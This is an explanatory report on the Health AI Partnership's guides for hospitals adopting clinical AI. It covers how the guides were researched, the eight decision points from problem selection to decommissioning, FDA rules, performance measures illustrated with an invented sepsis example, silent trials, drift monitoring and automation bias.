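# The Health AI Partnership's guides to adopting clinical AI

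## What the guides are and how they were written

The Health AI Partnership (HAIP) is a collaboration of US healthcare organizations, led from Duke University's health system. It publishes free online guides to using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care. Each guide is a short web page on one task, such as deciding which of a hospital's problems to tackle first. HAIP groups the guides under eight "key decision points", which run from choosing a problem to taking a product out of use.

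The guides are for the people who run hospitals and clinics and the clinicians who work in them. According to *Organizational Governance of AI*, a set of slides from Duke (Hasan and Sendak, 2024), they cover software that informs a diagnosis or treatment and software that ranks patients for a service, such as when a hospital schedules surgery or sorts emergency department arrivals. A model that scans records for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, would be a typical case.

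### Why hospitals want guidance

For most new medical technology, a hospital can rely on checks by others. The US Pharmacopeia sets standards for pharmacies that mix medicines to order, and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, certifies pharmacies that meet them. Hospital laboratories need a federal certificate before Medicare or Medicaid will pay for their tests. An internal committee reviews devices, and the purchasing groups that negotiate prices often run their own analyses. *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Kim, Boag and colleagues, 2023), the main published account of HAIP's early work, found no established system of this kind for AI.

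Kim and colleagues wrote that, as of 2023, many algorithms that support clinical decisions or control access to specialized services might lie outside the authority of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The law excludes certain software from the definition of a medical device, and some uses of AI may count as the practice of medicine, which the FDA does not regulate. Vendors have an incentive to present their products as exempt. When they succeed, the hospitals that buy the software have to check it themselves, and several may each repeat the same checks.

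Buyers are badly placed to do that work. They usually cannot see how a vendor developed an algorithm, or how well it has performed over time and at other sites. Few people have training in both medicine and data science, and Kim and colleagues judged that all but the largest research and teaching systems lacked the means to build AI or to evaluate someone else's. As a warning, they point out that Alexander Fleming spoke publicly about antibiotic resistance in 1945, but no federal rule made hospitals run antibiotic stewardship programs until 2019. The comparison is a decent argument for acting early, but it offers little evidence on whether written guides are the right action.

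More recent figures suggest the problem has grown. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that more than eight in ten US hospitals used AI in 2025. In *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity*, Gulamali, Kim and colleagues (2025) cite a study by Nong and colleagues in which only 61% of hospitals tested most or all of their AI products locally for accuracy, and 44% for bias. Gulamali and colleagues, who write for HAIP, see this as a sign that hospitals lack staff and money. Nong and colleagues also suspected that hospitals underestimate the risk of tools used in outpatient care. A free web page can help a hospital much more with a misjudged risk than with a shortage of data scientists.

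### Who set up the partnership

Duke Health, the Mayo Clinic, the University of California, Berkeley, and the law firm DLA Piper founded HAIP with money from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's founding announcement, *Health AI Partnership*, described a 12-month project to collect what health systems were already doing with AI and turn it into a free online curriculum. The founders presented the plan at an industry symposium in 2021, work began in April 2022, and HAIP released the guides in May 2023. The Moore Foundation has since paid for a two-year second phase, according to the institute's *Empowering Healthcare with Responsible AI*.

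Sources disagree about how many members HAIP had at the start. Kim and colleagues count 11 healthcare organizations and 2 partners:

- six large academic health systems: Duke Health, Hackensack Meridian Health, Jefferson Health, Michigan Medicine, NewYork-Presbyterian and UCSF Health
- two large systems with sites in several regions: Kaiser Permanente and the Mayo Clinic
- two nonprofit technology organizations that support safety-net providers, meaning those that mainly treat patients with low incomes or no insurance: OCHIN and the Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation
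- one Medicaid health plan, WellCare NC
- DLA Piper and UC Berkeley, as partners

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation counts ten organizations and four partners. The list in Healthcare Innovation's *Health AI Partnership Publishes Best-Practice Guides* (2023) explains the difference. It omits WellCare NC and adds the American Medical Association (AMA) and a federal observer, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, to DLA Piper and Berkeley. By March 2024, the Health AI Partnership (2024) reported at least 22 organizations and partners in its network.

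HAIP is a Duke program, not a separate legal entity, and its content, meetings and membership are free. *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* (Sendak, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares it with 20 other bodies that publish or hold meetings on AI in healthcare, and lists only HAIP as having no industry participation. HAIP's own people wrote the paper, so this is a self-description, but it fits the stated aim of writing for those who buy and use AI, without vendors taking part. Vendors may be kept at less of a distance in the second phase, because Duke's plans for it include closer relations with the AI industry.

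### What a guide contains

According to Smith's article for the AMA, *Health care AI is here. So is new guidance to use it*, each guide opens with why its task matters and then explains, step by step, how to do it. Under the first decision point, for example, separate guides help a hospital find problems across the organization, rank them, work out their downstream effects, establish their dimensions and judge whether a given technical approach suits them. Mark Sendak, one of HAIP's leaders at Duke, told the AMA that he expected people to look up one challenge, leave, and come back weeks later for a different one. The guides apply both to software a hospital builds and to software it buys.

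Hasan and Sendak sort the eight decision points into four stages of adoption. The table lists these alongside the subthemes that Kim and colleagues drew from their interviews.

| Stage, and where it begins and ends | Key decision point | Subthemes from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Problem identification and procurement: from a pain point to a budget | 1. Identify and prioritize a problem | Finding problems; ranking them; what AI can contribute |
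| | 2. Identify what an AI product needs to be a workable part of the solution | Requirements and feasibility; quality assurance; build or buy; agreement among those affected |
| Development and adaptation: from building or adapting an algorithm to a decision to use it in care | 3. Develop measures of outcomes and success | Model performance; success of the whole solution |
| | 4. Design a new workflow | Operational design; technical design |
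| | 5. Evaluate safety, effectiveness and equity on site, before clinical use | Data quality; validation; risk mitigation; integrate or abandon |
| Clinical integration: from rollout to a decision to make use standard | 6. Roll out the product, train staff and scale up | Communication; education and training; trust |
| Lifecycle management: from steady use to a decision to continue, update or retire | 7. Monitor and maintain the product and its surroundings | Technical, operational and outcome monitoring; how often to review; ownership |
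| | 8. Update or decommission | Updating; decommissioning |

### The design sprint

HAIP's researchers began with two strands of work that overlapped in time. One was a six-week design sprint with the consultancy IDEO.org in July and August 2022, to learn what kind of product health system leaders would find immediately useful. The team held seven video sessions: one with the project's leaders, three with health system leaders, two with outside experts in AI ethics and one with representatives of the partner sites. Each lasted one to two hours and had 15 to 30 participants, including the designers.

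In the unscripted sessions, participants worked through activities about where AI would make the most sense, who would decide to adopt it, how those people learn about new technology, and what part ethics and equity might play. IDEO.org's designers then drafted insights and paper prototypes, revised them with the project team, and took them back to the health system leaders for correction.

Several of the insights describe a tension. Leaders wanted standard procurement tied to outside benchmarks, but every institution had its own resources and difficulties. Hospitals adopted AI to help clinicians, but the clinicians were not ready to work with it and ended up with more to do. Where no shared framework existed, the incentives of individuals involved in the purchase outweighed safety and equity. These insights led to a prototype, a mock guideline for adopting AI, organized as a series of decision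 points because leaders already thought about new technology that way.

### The interviews

The other strand ran from April 2022 to January 2023. Kim and colleagues interviewed 89 people, using purposive sampling (picking people for their roles) and snowball sampling (asking participants to suggest others). Everyone they approached agreed to take part. Seventy worked at partner sites: 34 in technical roles, 19 in operations, 12 as clinicians and 5 in regulatory roles. Four of the technical and operational staff also held clinical posts. The other 19 were experts from outside healthcare organizations, recruited to supply views the health system sample lacked. Ten specialized in bias, three in ethics, three in community engagement, and one each in organizational behavior, regulation and credentialing.

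The interviews lasted 34 to 82 minutes. Before the interviews began, the team had divided AI adoption into the four stages in the table, and interviewers used a timer to spend at least ten minutes on each. One session had two interviewees, another had four, and the rest had one, so the paper's 89 participants took part in 85 sessions. This is probably why Hasan and Sendak speak of "85+" interviews.

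The researchers analyzed the interviews using a modified form of grounded theory, a method in which researchers develop categories from what people tell them. They coded the transcripts in two rounds. In the first, they gave the ideas short descriptive labels. In the second, they took the most frequent and significant labels and grouped similar ones. They then identified the main themes and subthemes and fitted them to the decision-point format from the sprint. They analyzed interviews while still recruiting participants, and stopped interviewing when new conversations produced no new themes, a point known as thematic saturation.

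### How much weight the method bears

Kim and colleagues write that their research "revealed" eight key decision points. The order of events supports a weaker claim. The team took the four stages from a 2020 paper by Sendak and other Duke researchers and wrote its questions around them. The sprint then produced the decision-point format, and the team finished sorting the interview material only after that, so the analysis was always going to produce a list of decision points. Gulamali and colleagues later described the eight as the product of nearly 90 interviews and did not mention the sprint.

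The effect is clearest at the eighth point. Many interviewees had never updated or retired a model, so they used the ten minutes set by the timer to talk about what they hoped to do.

So the eight points are partly an organizing choice, and another team could probably have drawn six or ten from the same transcripts. That is a minor defect at most in a practical tool, since a hospital committee needs a sequence it recognizes and the sprint looked for one. The 25 subthemes are closer to what people said and deserve more trust than the number eight. They still call for some caution, because the paper reports no measure of how consistently different coders labeled the same passage.

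The choice of sites is a bigger worry. Eight of the 11 healthcare organizations were large health systems, six of them academic, and the founding members included no small independent hospital or community clinic. Saturation doesn't solve this, because it means only that further interviews with similar people had stopped yielding anything new. A rural hospital with a two-person IT department might have raised problems that nobody at Duke or Kaiser Permanente has. OCHIN and Parkland partly offset this, since they work with safety-net providers every day, but they are technology organizations and can only report a clinic's troubles second hand. Kim and colleagues also don't break down the 70 partner-site interviewees by organization, so a reader can't tell how many came from those two.

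The other gap is that the study has no category for patients among its 89 interviewees. Yet one of the sprint's own insights was that organizations treat the clinician as the customer and leave patients and the community out of decisions that affect trust in their care. The study comes closest to including patients through three experts in community engagement and Alexandra Valladares, a community representative who helped lead the project and is a co-author of the paper. She gave the community a voice on the team, but one person can hardly represent the patients of 11 organizations.

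The outside experts are a better corrective because more than half of them worked on bias, a subject on which a health system's staff may be poor judges of their own practice. HAIP also asked the public to comment on the guides by June 16, 2023. Anyone could respond, including people at the small hospitals that the interviews had missed, but the guides had come out only in May, so a busy clinic would have needed to hear about them quickly.

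### From interviews to guides, and keeping them current

Hasan and Sendak count 31 guides at the end of HAIP's first phase, while the paper has 25 subthemes, and the two lists do not match one to one. The first decision point, for example, has three subthemes but, in Smith's account, five guides. Two of these guides correspond directly to subthemes, and a third, on technical approaches, roughly does. The other two, on downstream effects and the dimensions of a problem, have no subtheme to themselves. Kim and colleagues explain how they arrived at the decision points and subthemes, but not who drafted the guides or how the drafters turned a range of reported practices into one set of recommended steps. This omission matters because interviewees often disagreed or described aspirations, and somebody had to choose among their answers.

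When HAIP released the guides, it promised to update them regularly. Healthcare Innovation reported that new material would come from further interviews and workshops, and that HAIP was inviting healthcare leaders to add guides and revise existing ones. For the second phase, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation planned a repeatable update process, with guide authors from varied backgrounds and case studies from member organizations. Neither announcement gives a frequency for updates.

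The interviews ended in January 2023. By 2025, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 77% of hospitals used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI, largely because of scribes, tools that turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a draft note. Scribes don't recommend treatments or rank patients, so they fall outside the guides' original scope.

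## From choosing a problem to deciding whether to go live

Decision points 1 to 5 cover everything a hospital does with an AI product before clinicians act on its output. The interviews by Kim and colleagues provide the fullest public account of these steps. Slides from Duke add real cases, though from an unusually well-equipped health system. Neither source tests whether hospitals that follow the steps get better results.

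### Choosing a problem

At decision point 1, a hospital decides which problem to fund and whether AI should be part of the solution. In some of the interviewees' organizations, frontline staff brought their daily frustrations to leaders. In others, leaders chose areas for investment before frontline staff had asked. When leaders made the choice, interviewees thought it especially important to involve staff who knew the problem firsthand. They also wanted early contact with end users, because the people who do the extra work are not always the ones who benefit. Some also aspired to involve underserved communities this early.

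Duke combines the two routes in a yearly competition. According to Hasan and Sendak, leaders name four or five priorities, staff propose problems that fit them, and the managers who control resources help shape the proposals. Reviewers choose about 20 proposals for oral pitches, then narrow those to about 10. Over 11 years, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation received more than 740 proposals and took on more than 90 projects.

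Vendors can disrupt either route. One technical employee told Kim and colleagues that faculty members with a connection to a company had brought its AI into their own department. The central team sometimes found out only later that nobody had done the usual risk and security assessments. Some organizations had set up committees with enterprise-wide authority to prevent this.

Interviewees mentioned different criteria for ranking problems, including how severe a condition is, how many patients have it, how urgent and feasible a fix would be, and whether existing software could solve the problem. One used "harm, heat and heart", meaning harm (figures showing that the hospital does worse than its peers), heat (problems on which it has to take a stand) and heart (patients' stories). Interviewees also warned that well-funded departments such as radiology and cardiology can get their problems solved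 before those of pediatrics or women's health. A competition like Duke's could easily make that worse, since writing a good proposal takes staff time.

The last question at this point is whether the problem needs AI at all. Interviewees described many cases in which simple decision logic would do, at lower cost and with more transparency. A rule that flags any patient with a fever and a fast heart rate needs no training data, and a nurse can see why it flagged someone. An expert on bias was unimpressed by AI that reads an X-ray as a radiologist would, because hospitals already have radiologists, and preferred AI that separates easy cases from hard ones. Smith reports that HAIP's guides always present AI as one component of a solution, alongside others such as workflows, education and feedback.

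### Requirements, vendors and whether to build

At decision point 2, the hospital works out whether an AI product is feasible and where to get one. Interviewees listed the resources needed: money, time, usable data, IT infrastructure, sometimes regulatory approval, and staff who know data science, engineering and clinical practice. Departments often held these resources separately and duplicated each other's assessments, so interviewees recommended a central team. Clinical, technical and operational specialists all have to agree, and interviewees found it hard to work out which people to involve.

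To evaluate a vendor's product, interviewees read the published literature and asked whether anyone had validated the software on patients like theirs, whether it worked equally well across groups, and whether it fitted their workflow and IT systems. They often could not proceed because the vendor did not have the documents they needed or would not share them.

HAIP has since published a free AI Vendor Disclosure Framework to deal with this. Healthcare Innovation's *Collaborative Develops AI Vendor Disclosure Framework* lists five areas a hospital should ask about:

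- what the system does and whom it affects
- how well it performs, including its biases, risks and regulatory status
- how the vendor secures, checks, reuses and keeps data
- what integration requires, including the total cost
- what support and monitoring the vendor will provide after launch

Mark Sendak, who helped write it, argues that the short summaries vendors give to clinicians are not detailed enough to base a purchase on. He now runs Vega Health, which is assembling a marketplace of healthcare AI, so he has a commercial interest in how hospitals buy. His complaint, though, matches what the interviewees said before the company existed. The framework can't make vendors answer questions, and a small clinic may have little leverage over a large vendor. Federal rules may help more. Balu and Hasan (2025), in *Bridging the AI Digital Divide in the Safety Net*, point to one, HTI-1, which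 requires developers of health software to disclose information about their algorithms to purchasers.

Interviewees leaned toward building a model when the market had no suitable product or when they distrusted the one on offer. A hospital that builds a model can see how it works, and one expert thought that organizations with enough patients and expertise tend to do better with their own. Organizations without the data or the staff preferred to buy, and a rural hospital with no data scientists can realistically only buy a model or do without one. Buying let organizations concentrate on implementation, where interviewees thought they had most to learn. It was not always cheaper, because adapting a bought model to a new setting costs money, and it did not free the hospital from regulation or liability.

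### The FDA problem

The regulatory burden can determine whether a project goes ahead. An expert on regulation told Kim and colleagues that people often asked how to change an idea to avoid FDA rules, because compliance takes so much more time and money. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms and test results, and support a professional's decision. The professional must also be able to check the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

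In its 2022 guidance, the FDA decided that software giving a risk score for a specific disease failed these conditions and was therefore a medical device. Sendak, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthening the use of artificial intelligence within healthcare delivery organizations*, used sepsis to show the dilemma this created for the 6,129 hospitals in the United States. Sepsis software was in broad, routine use, yet they found no commercial product with FDA clearance. A hospital could keep its software and risk breaking the rules, or turn it off and risk missing patients with sepsis. The researchers found no public reports of hospitals turning their software off over compliance, or of the FDA acting against hospitals for using it. They proposed policy changes that would let hospitals keep using AI while addressing the FDA's concerns about safety, effectiveness and equity.

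The lack of enforcement suggests that hospitals were managing the dilemma without much difficulty, although few hospital lawyers would want to rely on it. The patient-safety half of the argument also assumes that the software helps, which it may not. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, an account of Duke's sepsis system, reports that previous alerts at Duke for deteriorating patients caused alarm fatigue and did not improve outcomes.

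In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its position on some risk scores. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that the agency will no longer require review of certain scores, such as one that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same score would still need review if it predicted an event within 24 hours. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), keeps software for critical, time-sensitive decisions under regulation because clinicians are unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. Sepsis alerts almost certainly belong in this category.

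The other change is that hospitals can now buy a cleared product. MedCity News (2026) reported the clearance of Bayesian Health's sepsis tool, and epocrates, a medical reference service, described it as the first for screening patients before a clinician suspects sepsis. Hospitals that use it can seek extra Medicare payment. This helps hospitals that buy a tool, but those that built their own sepsis model are still running an uncleared one. Bayesian's founder says the company spent years working with the FDA on definitions, validation at varied hospitals and a monitoring plan, and few hospitals could do that for software they don't intend to sell.

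*Addressing the “elephant in the room” of AI clinical decision support* proposed that regulators oversee the organization, rather than each product, when a hospital develops many tools for local use, often with a vendor. Companies selling a single device to a wide market would still face product-by-product review. This approach would suit a place like Duke but would do less for a clinic that lacks the staff to pass an inspection of its processes.

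### Measuring the model and measuring care

At decision point 3, the hospital defines success before it sees the results. Interviewees found this hard because people wanted different things. For example, clinicians talked about quality of life, while managers talked about readmissions and use of resources.

An invented example illustrates the usual performance measures. A hospital tries a sepsis model on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. The model correctly flags 40 of those 50, but it also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 patients without sepsis.

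| Measure | What it tells the hospital | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags | 40 of 50, or 80% |
| False negative rate | Share of patients with sepsis whom it misses | 10 of 50, or 20% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without sepsis whom it leaves alone | 855 of 950, or 90% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alerts that are right | 40 of 135, or about 30% |
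| Number needed to evaluate | Alerts a clinician must check to find one real case (1 divided by positive predictive value) | About 3.4 |

Accuracy alone would be misleading here. The model classifies 895 of the 1,000 patients correctly (89.5%), but a model that never raised an alert would classify 950 correctly.

A vendor's positive predictive value may not hold at another hospital either. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so only about one alert in 13 would be right. The hospital therefore has to ask how common sepsis is among the patients it plans to screen.

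All these figures depend on the threshold, the score above which the model raises an alert. One expert on bias advised hospitals to check false positive and false negative rates at the threshold they expect to use. The expert favored the false negative rate for questions of equity, because it measures how often people who need something don't get it. Interviewees also often cited the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. AUROC is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show how many alerts a nurse should expect.

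If staff take ten minutes to answer each alert, the hypothetical hospital's 135 alerts will take 22.5 hours of staff time, nearly 16 of them on false alarms. That may be worthwhile, since delay in treating sepsis is dangerous. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* cites a rise in mortality of about 8% for each hour without treatment. It also reports that sepsis alerts tend to favor sensitivity over specificity, and that many trainees find them disruptive and unhelpful.

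Even a good model may not improve care. Some of the 40 patients it flagged may already have been on antibiotics, in which case their doctors learned nothing from the alert. Hasan and Sendak list model performance as only one of six kinds of measure. The others are software performance, clinical effectiveness, usability, safety and security, and business results. For sepsis, the invented hospital might track the time to first antibiotic, admissions to intensive care, and deaths. It would need to record all three before launch to have a baseline.

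### Designing the workflow

At decision point 4, the hospital decides who will see the tool's output, where it will appear and what those people should do next. Interviewees wanted end users to help design this, because the people who build algorithms tend to know little about the work on a ward. One operations employee described asking nurses where to put the monitors so that the tool would not be a burden.

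An expert on bias gave Kim and colleagues an example of how this goes wrong. The expert's lab had worked on an autocomplete tool for triage notes, which emergency department staff write when deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The tool seemed an obvious success and its suggestions were "pretty spot on", but clinicians used it less than expected because it didn't fit the way they worked. This is one person's recollection, without usage figures. Still, watching staff write notes for an afternoon might have revealed the problem, which no measure of model performance would have predicted.

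Collecting the data a model needs can also interfere with clinical work. One clinician objected to the idea of reminding nurses to record a measure of cognitive decline every shift just because a model needed it. Others wanted simple displays, ideally a single number or color in one place in the patient's record.

The sources disagree on how much a workflow should change. Interviewees advised staying close to the existing one, but Hasan and Sendak's slides say "Don't rely on existing workflows" and quote a rapid response nurse who welcomed a new responsibility created for the role.

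Both can be right, depending on the task. Autocomplete helps with a job that someone already does, so it has to fit that job. A sepsis model creates a new job, watching patients whom nobody yet thinks are very ill, and a busy ward may have no one free to do it. Duke's leaders also found that sepsis patients often received individual parts of the recommended treatment but missed the follow-up steps due at three and six hours. Better detection alone could not fix this, so they wanted a system that would also coordinate treatment.

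### Testing on site

At decision point 5, the hospital does its own evaluation before clinical use. Interviewees said that business administrators who didn't know enough about patient care typically did this evaluation, and they insisted that clinicians take part.

The work starts with checking the data. Hospitals may store the same blood test under several names, and a model that reads only one will miss results. For its pediatric sepsis model, Duke ran 389 checks on whether data were complete, in the right format and plausible. A model for side effects of immune therapy needed 1,034. Hasan and Sendak put these checks under decision point 2, which makes sense for a hospital that builds its own models, since bad data can end a project early.

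Many organizations then wanted a silent trial, in which the model runs on live patient data but nobody giving care sees the output. Duke's pediatric sepsis model shows why such a trial is useful. The team trained it on 17,491 hospital visits from November 2016 to December 2020 and tested it on 6,545 visits from the following 18 months. It did well on the later visits, with an AUROC of 0.862. At a threshold that caught half the sepsis cases, about 61% of alerts were correct.

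The team then ran it silently for two months, on 1,475 visits. They expected 2 alarms a day and got 30. The model was flagging almost every child in the emergency department within an hour of arrival.

The cause was label leakage, meaning that the data the model learned from contained information about the answer. The team retrained the model without a processing step called layer normalization. On the original test data, its AUROC fell only from 0.816 to 0.782, but a measure that summarizes the share of correct alerts across all thresholds fell from 0.483 to 0.01. The model had been nearly useless all along, and a hospital that looked only at AUROC could have missed this. The fault had not shown up in tests on newer records either. Launching this model would have overwhelmed an emergency department with alarms, though we can't tell from a single case how often silent trials catch such errors.

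A silent trial can't show how clinicians will respond to alerts, because they never see them, so some organizations follow it with a pilot on a subset of patients. A silent trial also needs a reliable way to decide who had the condition. Duke's definition of sepsis required a blood culture, four days of antibiotics and acute organ dysfunction. A child whose sepsis no doctor suspected, and who therefore never had a blood culture, could not count as a case. Interviewees worried about this kind of flaw because poor access to care affects what gets recorded about a patient. Some compared the model's output with patient charts. One team also had physicians judge cases independently, to see whether they agreed with the model as often as with each other.

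Interviewees recommended checking results for different groups of patients, and one thought that a hospital with very few resources should do this even if it did nothing else. Suppose that, in the invented example, 30 of the 50 patients with sepsis belong to one group and 20 to another. The overall false negative rate is 20%, but the model misses 3 of the 30 patients in the first group (10%) and 7 of the 20 in the second (35%).

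The hospital would first have to check whether the gap is real. With so few cases, a difference at least this extreme would occur about 7% of the time even if the model worked equally well for both groups (Fisher's exact test). The gap is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but that doesn't justify launching the model. It would be sensible to extend the silent trial until more cases come in, and meanwhile to read the records of the seven missed patients. They may have had fewer blood tests, or symptoms that staff recorded differently.

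Interviewees suggested adjusting the threshold if the gap persists. Suppose a lower threshold for the second group catches four more of its patients but adds 40 false alarms. The model would miss 3 of 20 in that group, or 15%, while the share of all alerts that are correct would fall from about 30% to 25%. The hospital would have to decide whether nurses can absorb the extra work. It would also have to justify treating two patients with the same score differently. Retraining on better data might avoid both problems, but it takes longer, and a hospital that bought the model would probably need the vendor to do it.

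### Launching or stopping

After the evaluation, the organization decides whether to integrate the product into care or abandon it. Interviewees said their organizations dropped models that had lost their value, cost too much, could not work with other systems or failed in a pilot. One operations employee said their organization stopped after a silent trial because the model wasn't worth the expense and staff were not going to set up the intervention it was meant to trigger. It is better to learn this in a silent trial than after a launch. Those who went ahead favored a gradual start, to limit the harm from unforeseen problems.

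Interviewees thought the decision to go live should rest on data and that a hospital should be free to stop at any stage. Many lacked a standard way to make that decision. Duke has had one since January 2021, an oversight program that reviews each algorithm as it moves between phases of its lifecycle. Reviewers look at clinical value and safety, fairness, usability, transparency and regulatory compliance. Hasan and Sendak also describe an unnamed institution that had strong data infrastructure but no internal validation and no systematic way to decide on a rollout.

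Some products never reach this decision, because the companies that supply electronic health records offer AI features that a hospital can simply switch on. An expert on regulation told Kim and colleagues that the vast majority of health systems probably do so without any technical or compliance review, because the feature sounds useful. One interviewee's organization was compiling a catalog of the AI it already had, to see which problems it could solve without buying anything new. Such a catalog would also show a hospital which products it had adopted without a review.

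## Rollout, monitoring and retirement

Decision points 6 to 8 cover the use of an AI product from when staff first see its output to when the hospital switches it off. The advice Kim and colleagues collected on the later stages draws on less experience, because many interviewees had never updated or withdrawn a model.

### Preparing staff

At decision point 6, the hospital launches the product. Interviewees thought a rollout plan should tell staff when the tool will enter their workflow, who will use it, how to use it, where to get help and how to give feedback. It should also explain the immediate and long-term benefits. The plan has to reach people other than the end users. If a sepsis alert goes to a rapid response nurse, for example, the doctors on the ward need to know why that nurse is calling them.

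Such messages worked better when they came from a leader staff trusted or a clinical champion, meaning a clinician who promotes the tool to colleagues. Even a well-publicized launch can fail. One technical employee described a rollout with "a lot of communication", after which usage data showed that people were not using the tool.

Interviewees wanted training to suit each person's role and the size of the change. Hospitals often relied on online courses and webinars. An expert on bias preferred to have clinicians practice on the tool itself, with perhaps 100 in a room working through ten prepared cases. The expert conceded that hospitals with few resources might not manage this. Practice has a clear advantage over a webinar because the organizers can include cases the model gets wrong.

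Duke also gives clinicians a "Model Facts" label. According to Balu and Hasan, the label covers the model's purpose, how and when to use it, when not to use it, how well it performs and its limitations. The template is free, so a hospital could ask a vendor to fill one in.

### Trust and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. For example, a nurse who would normally worry about a feverish patient might relax because the model gave a low score. Interviewees wanted clinicians to trust a tool enough to find it useful, but not so much that they let it decide for them.

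They suggested that developers explain the model in person to end users, or at least to clinicians whom end users trust. They also recommended showing evidence from the hospital's own patients and involving end users from the start. One organization built a report that lists the five main predictors behind a high-risk score, with the relevant data from the patient's record.

Most of this advice is about raising trust, and little of it would restrain someone who already trusts the tool too much. The list of predictors may do both, since a clinician who sees that a score depends on an outdated test result can give that score less weight.

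An expert on regulation was more pessimistic, arguing that doctors stop checking a system that is nearly always right and ignore one that is often wrong. A system that was wrong just often enough to keep them checking might avoid both problems, but the expert doubted that any product would stay at that level, or that so much checking would be a good use of a doctor's time. This is a serious objection to any safety plan that depends on clinicians catching the model's errors. If the expert is right, a more accurate model could get less scrutiny, so the hospital would need to measure whether clinicians still check it.

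### Technical, operational and outcome monitoring

At decision point 7, the hospital monitors the product in routine use. Technical monitoring checks whether the model still performs as intended. The main concern is drift, in which performance changes after launch because patients, care or data have changed. An expert on bias told Kim and colleagues that the cause can be as mundane as a new format for diagnostic codes or a different X-ray machine.

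In both cases, the model's input no longer resembles its training data. Until 2015, diabetes codes in US hospitals began with 250, but codes for type 2 diabetes now begin with E11. A model that recognized only the old codes would process a newly diagnosed patient as if they didn't have diabetes, without showing an error message. A new X-ray machine might produce images with different contrast, which a model could misread as disease. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) reports that most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring, so a hospital could easily miss such a change.

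Larger events cause drift too. Ravi Parikh, a researcher quoted by Scientific American, believes the pandemic weakened several clinical algorithms. The standard for accuracy can also change. If doctors adopt a new definition of sepsis, a model may still predict sepsis accurately by the old definition.

Operational monitoring checks whether staff still use the product as the hospital intended. Interviewees considered staff turnover the biggest difficulty here. Nurses who attended the launch training leave, and their replacements may not know the tool exists or what to do when it raises an alert. One technical employee said clinics had accumulated many tools that nobody used, partly because staff could barely keep up with their existing work. Newer tools also displaced older ones. These problems would not show up in the model's AUROC, because the model keeps scoring patients even when staff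 don't use the scores.

Outcome monitoring measures whether patients, staff and the hospital's finances are better off. One team with a model related to depression planned to track referrals and patients' long-term depression instead of the model's accuracy. The team reasoned that if the model worked, patients would get treatment that would change the outcome.

It is hard to know how much of any improvement to credit to the AI. Suppose a hospital launches a sepsis model along with a new treatment protocol and a nurse to respond to alerts, and deaths fall from 10 to 8 per 100 cases. The hospital can't tell from this which of the three helped. A staged launch would give better evidence. The hospital could introduce the protocol and the nurse on every ward but the model on only some of them, and then compare the wards. Interviewees also found that measures chosen before launch became less relevant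 over the years.

### How often to check, and whose job it is

Review intervals in the interviews ranged from continuous monitoring to once every three years. Some of that variation is reasonable. According to Balu and Hasan, Duke's scheme has continuous checks on incoming data, comparisons of model performance every month, quarter or year, and outcome reviews twice a year for most products. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Monitoring* recommends closer monitoring for riskier tools, so a model that affects treatment would get more attention than one that schedules appointments.

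Three years is still a long time to go without reviewing anything that affects treatment. A hospital that reviewed a model at the end of 2019 would not have reviewed it again until the end of 2022, nearly three years into the COVID-19 pandemic. Interviewees recommended an extra check after an unexpected event or a change such as new equipment. These checks would probably catch the X-ray problem sooner than a fixed schedule.

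They also suggested giving users a way to report concerns, which would make monitoring less laborious. One technical employee doubted that users could diagnose a fault, since they would see only that "the computer is telling them something funky". Such a report is still useful if someone investigates it. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a blameless review in which staff from several disciplines reconstruct how an AI-related error or near miss happened. These reviews are modeled on the meetings where doctors discuss deaths and complications, and would supplement routine monitoring.

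Often no one was clearly responsible for this work. Interviewees tended to favor a central group with its own resources. One clinician wanted three parties to share responsibility for each model: its clinical owner, its developer or vendor, and a statistician to check that it still predicts accurately. IHI describes a similar arrangement at some organizations, with an IT professional, a data scientist and a clinical lead. An expert on bias warned against leaving everything to the clinician who championed the project, because that person already has a full-time job.

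Other research suggests that the interviewees' organizations were not unusual. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports that most institutions or research groups monitored their models by ad hoc methods. One senior informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier the hospital had monitored nothing, and that its first improvement was a yearly check. Vendors often provide little help. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools for healthcare had a plan for surveillance after launch.

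### Updating or withdrawing a product

Decision point 8 covers what to do when monitoring finds a problem. Interviewees said they would consider an update after a change in clinical care, in the results of the intervention or in the IT environment. They advised finding out what was wrong before making an update. If performance was still good but usage had fallen, one expert on bias would talk to half a dozen users about alarm fatigue or the interface before changing the algorithm.

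One technical employee argued that there is no simple way to correct drift by retraining a model on recent data, because the model has changed the care that those data record. In an invented example, a model flags 100 patients as likely to return to the hospital, and 40 of them would do so without help. Nurses phone all 100, and the calls keep 20 of the 40 at home. The records now show only 20 readmissions, so the model's positive predictive value appears to have fallen from 40% to 20%, even though its predictions were as good as before.

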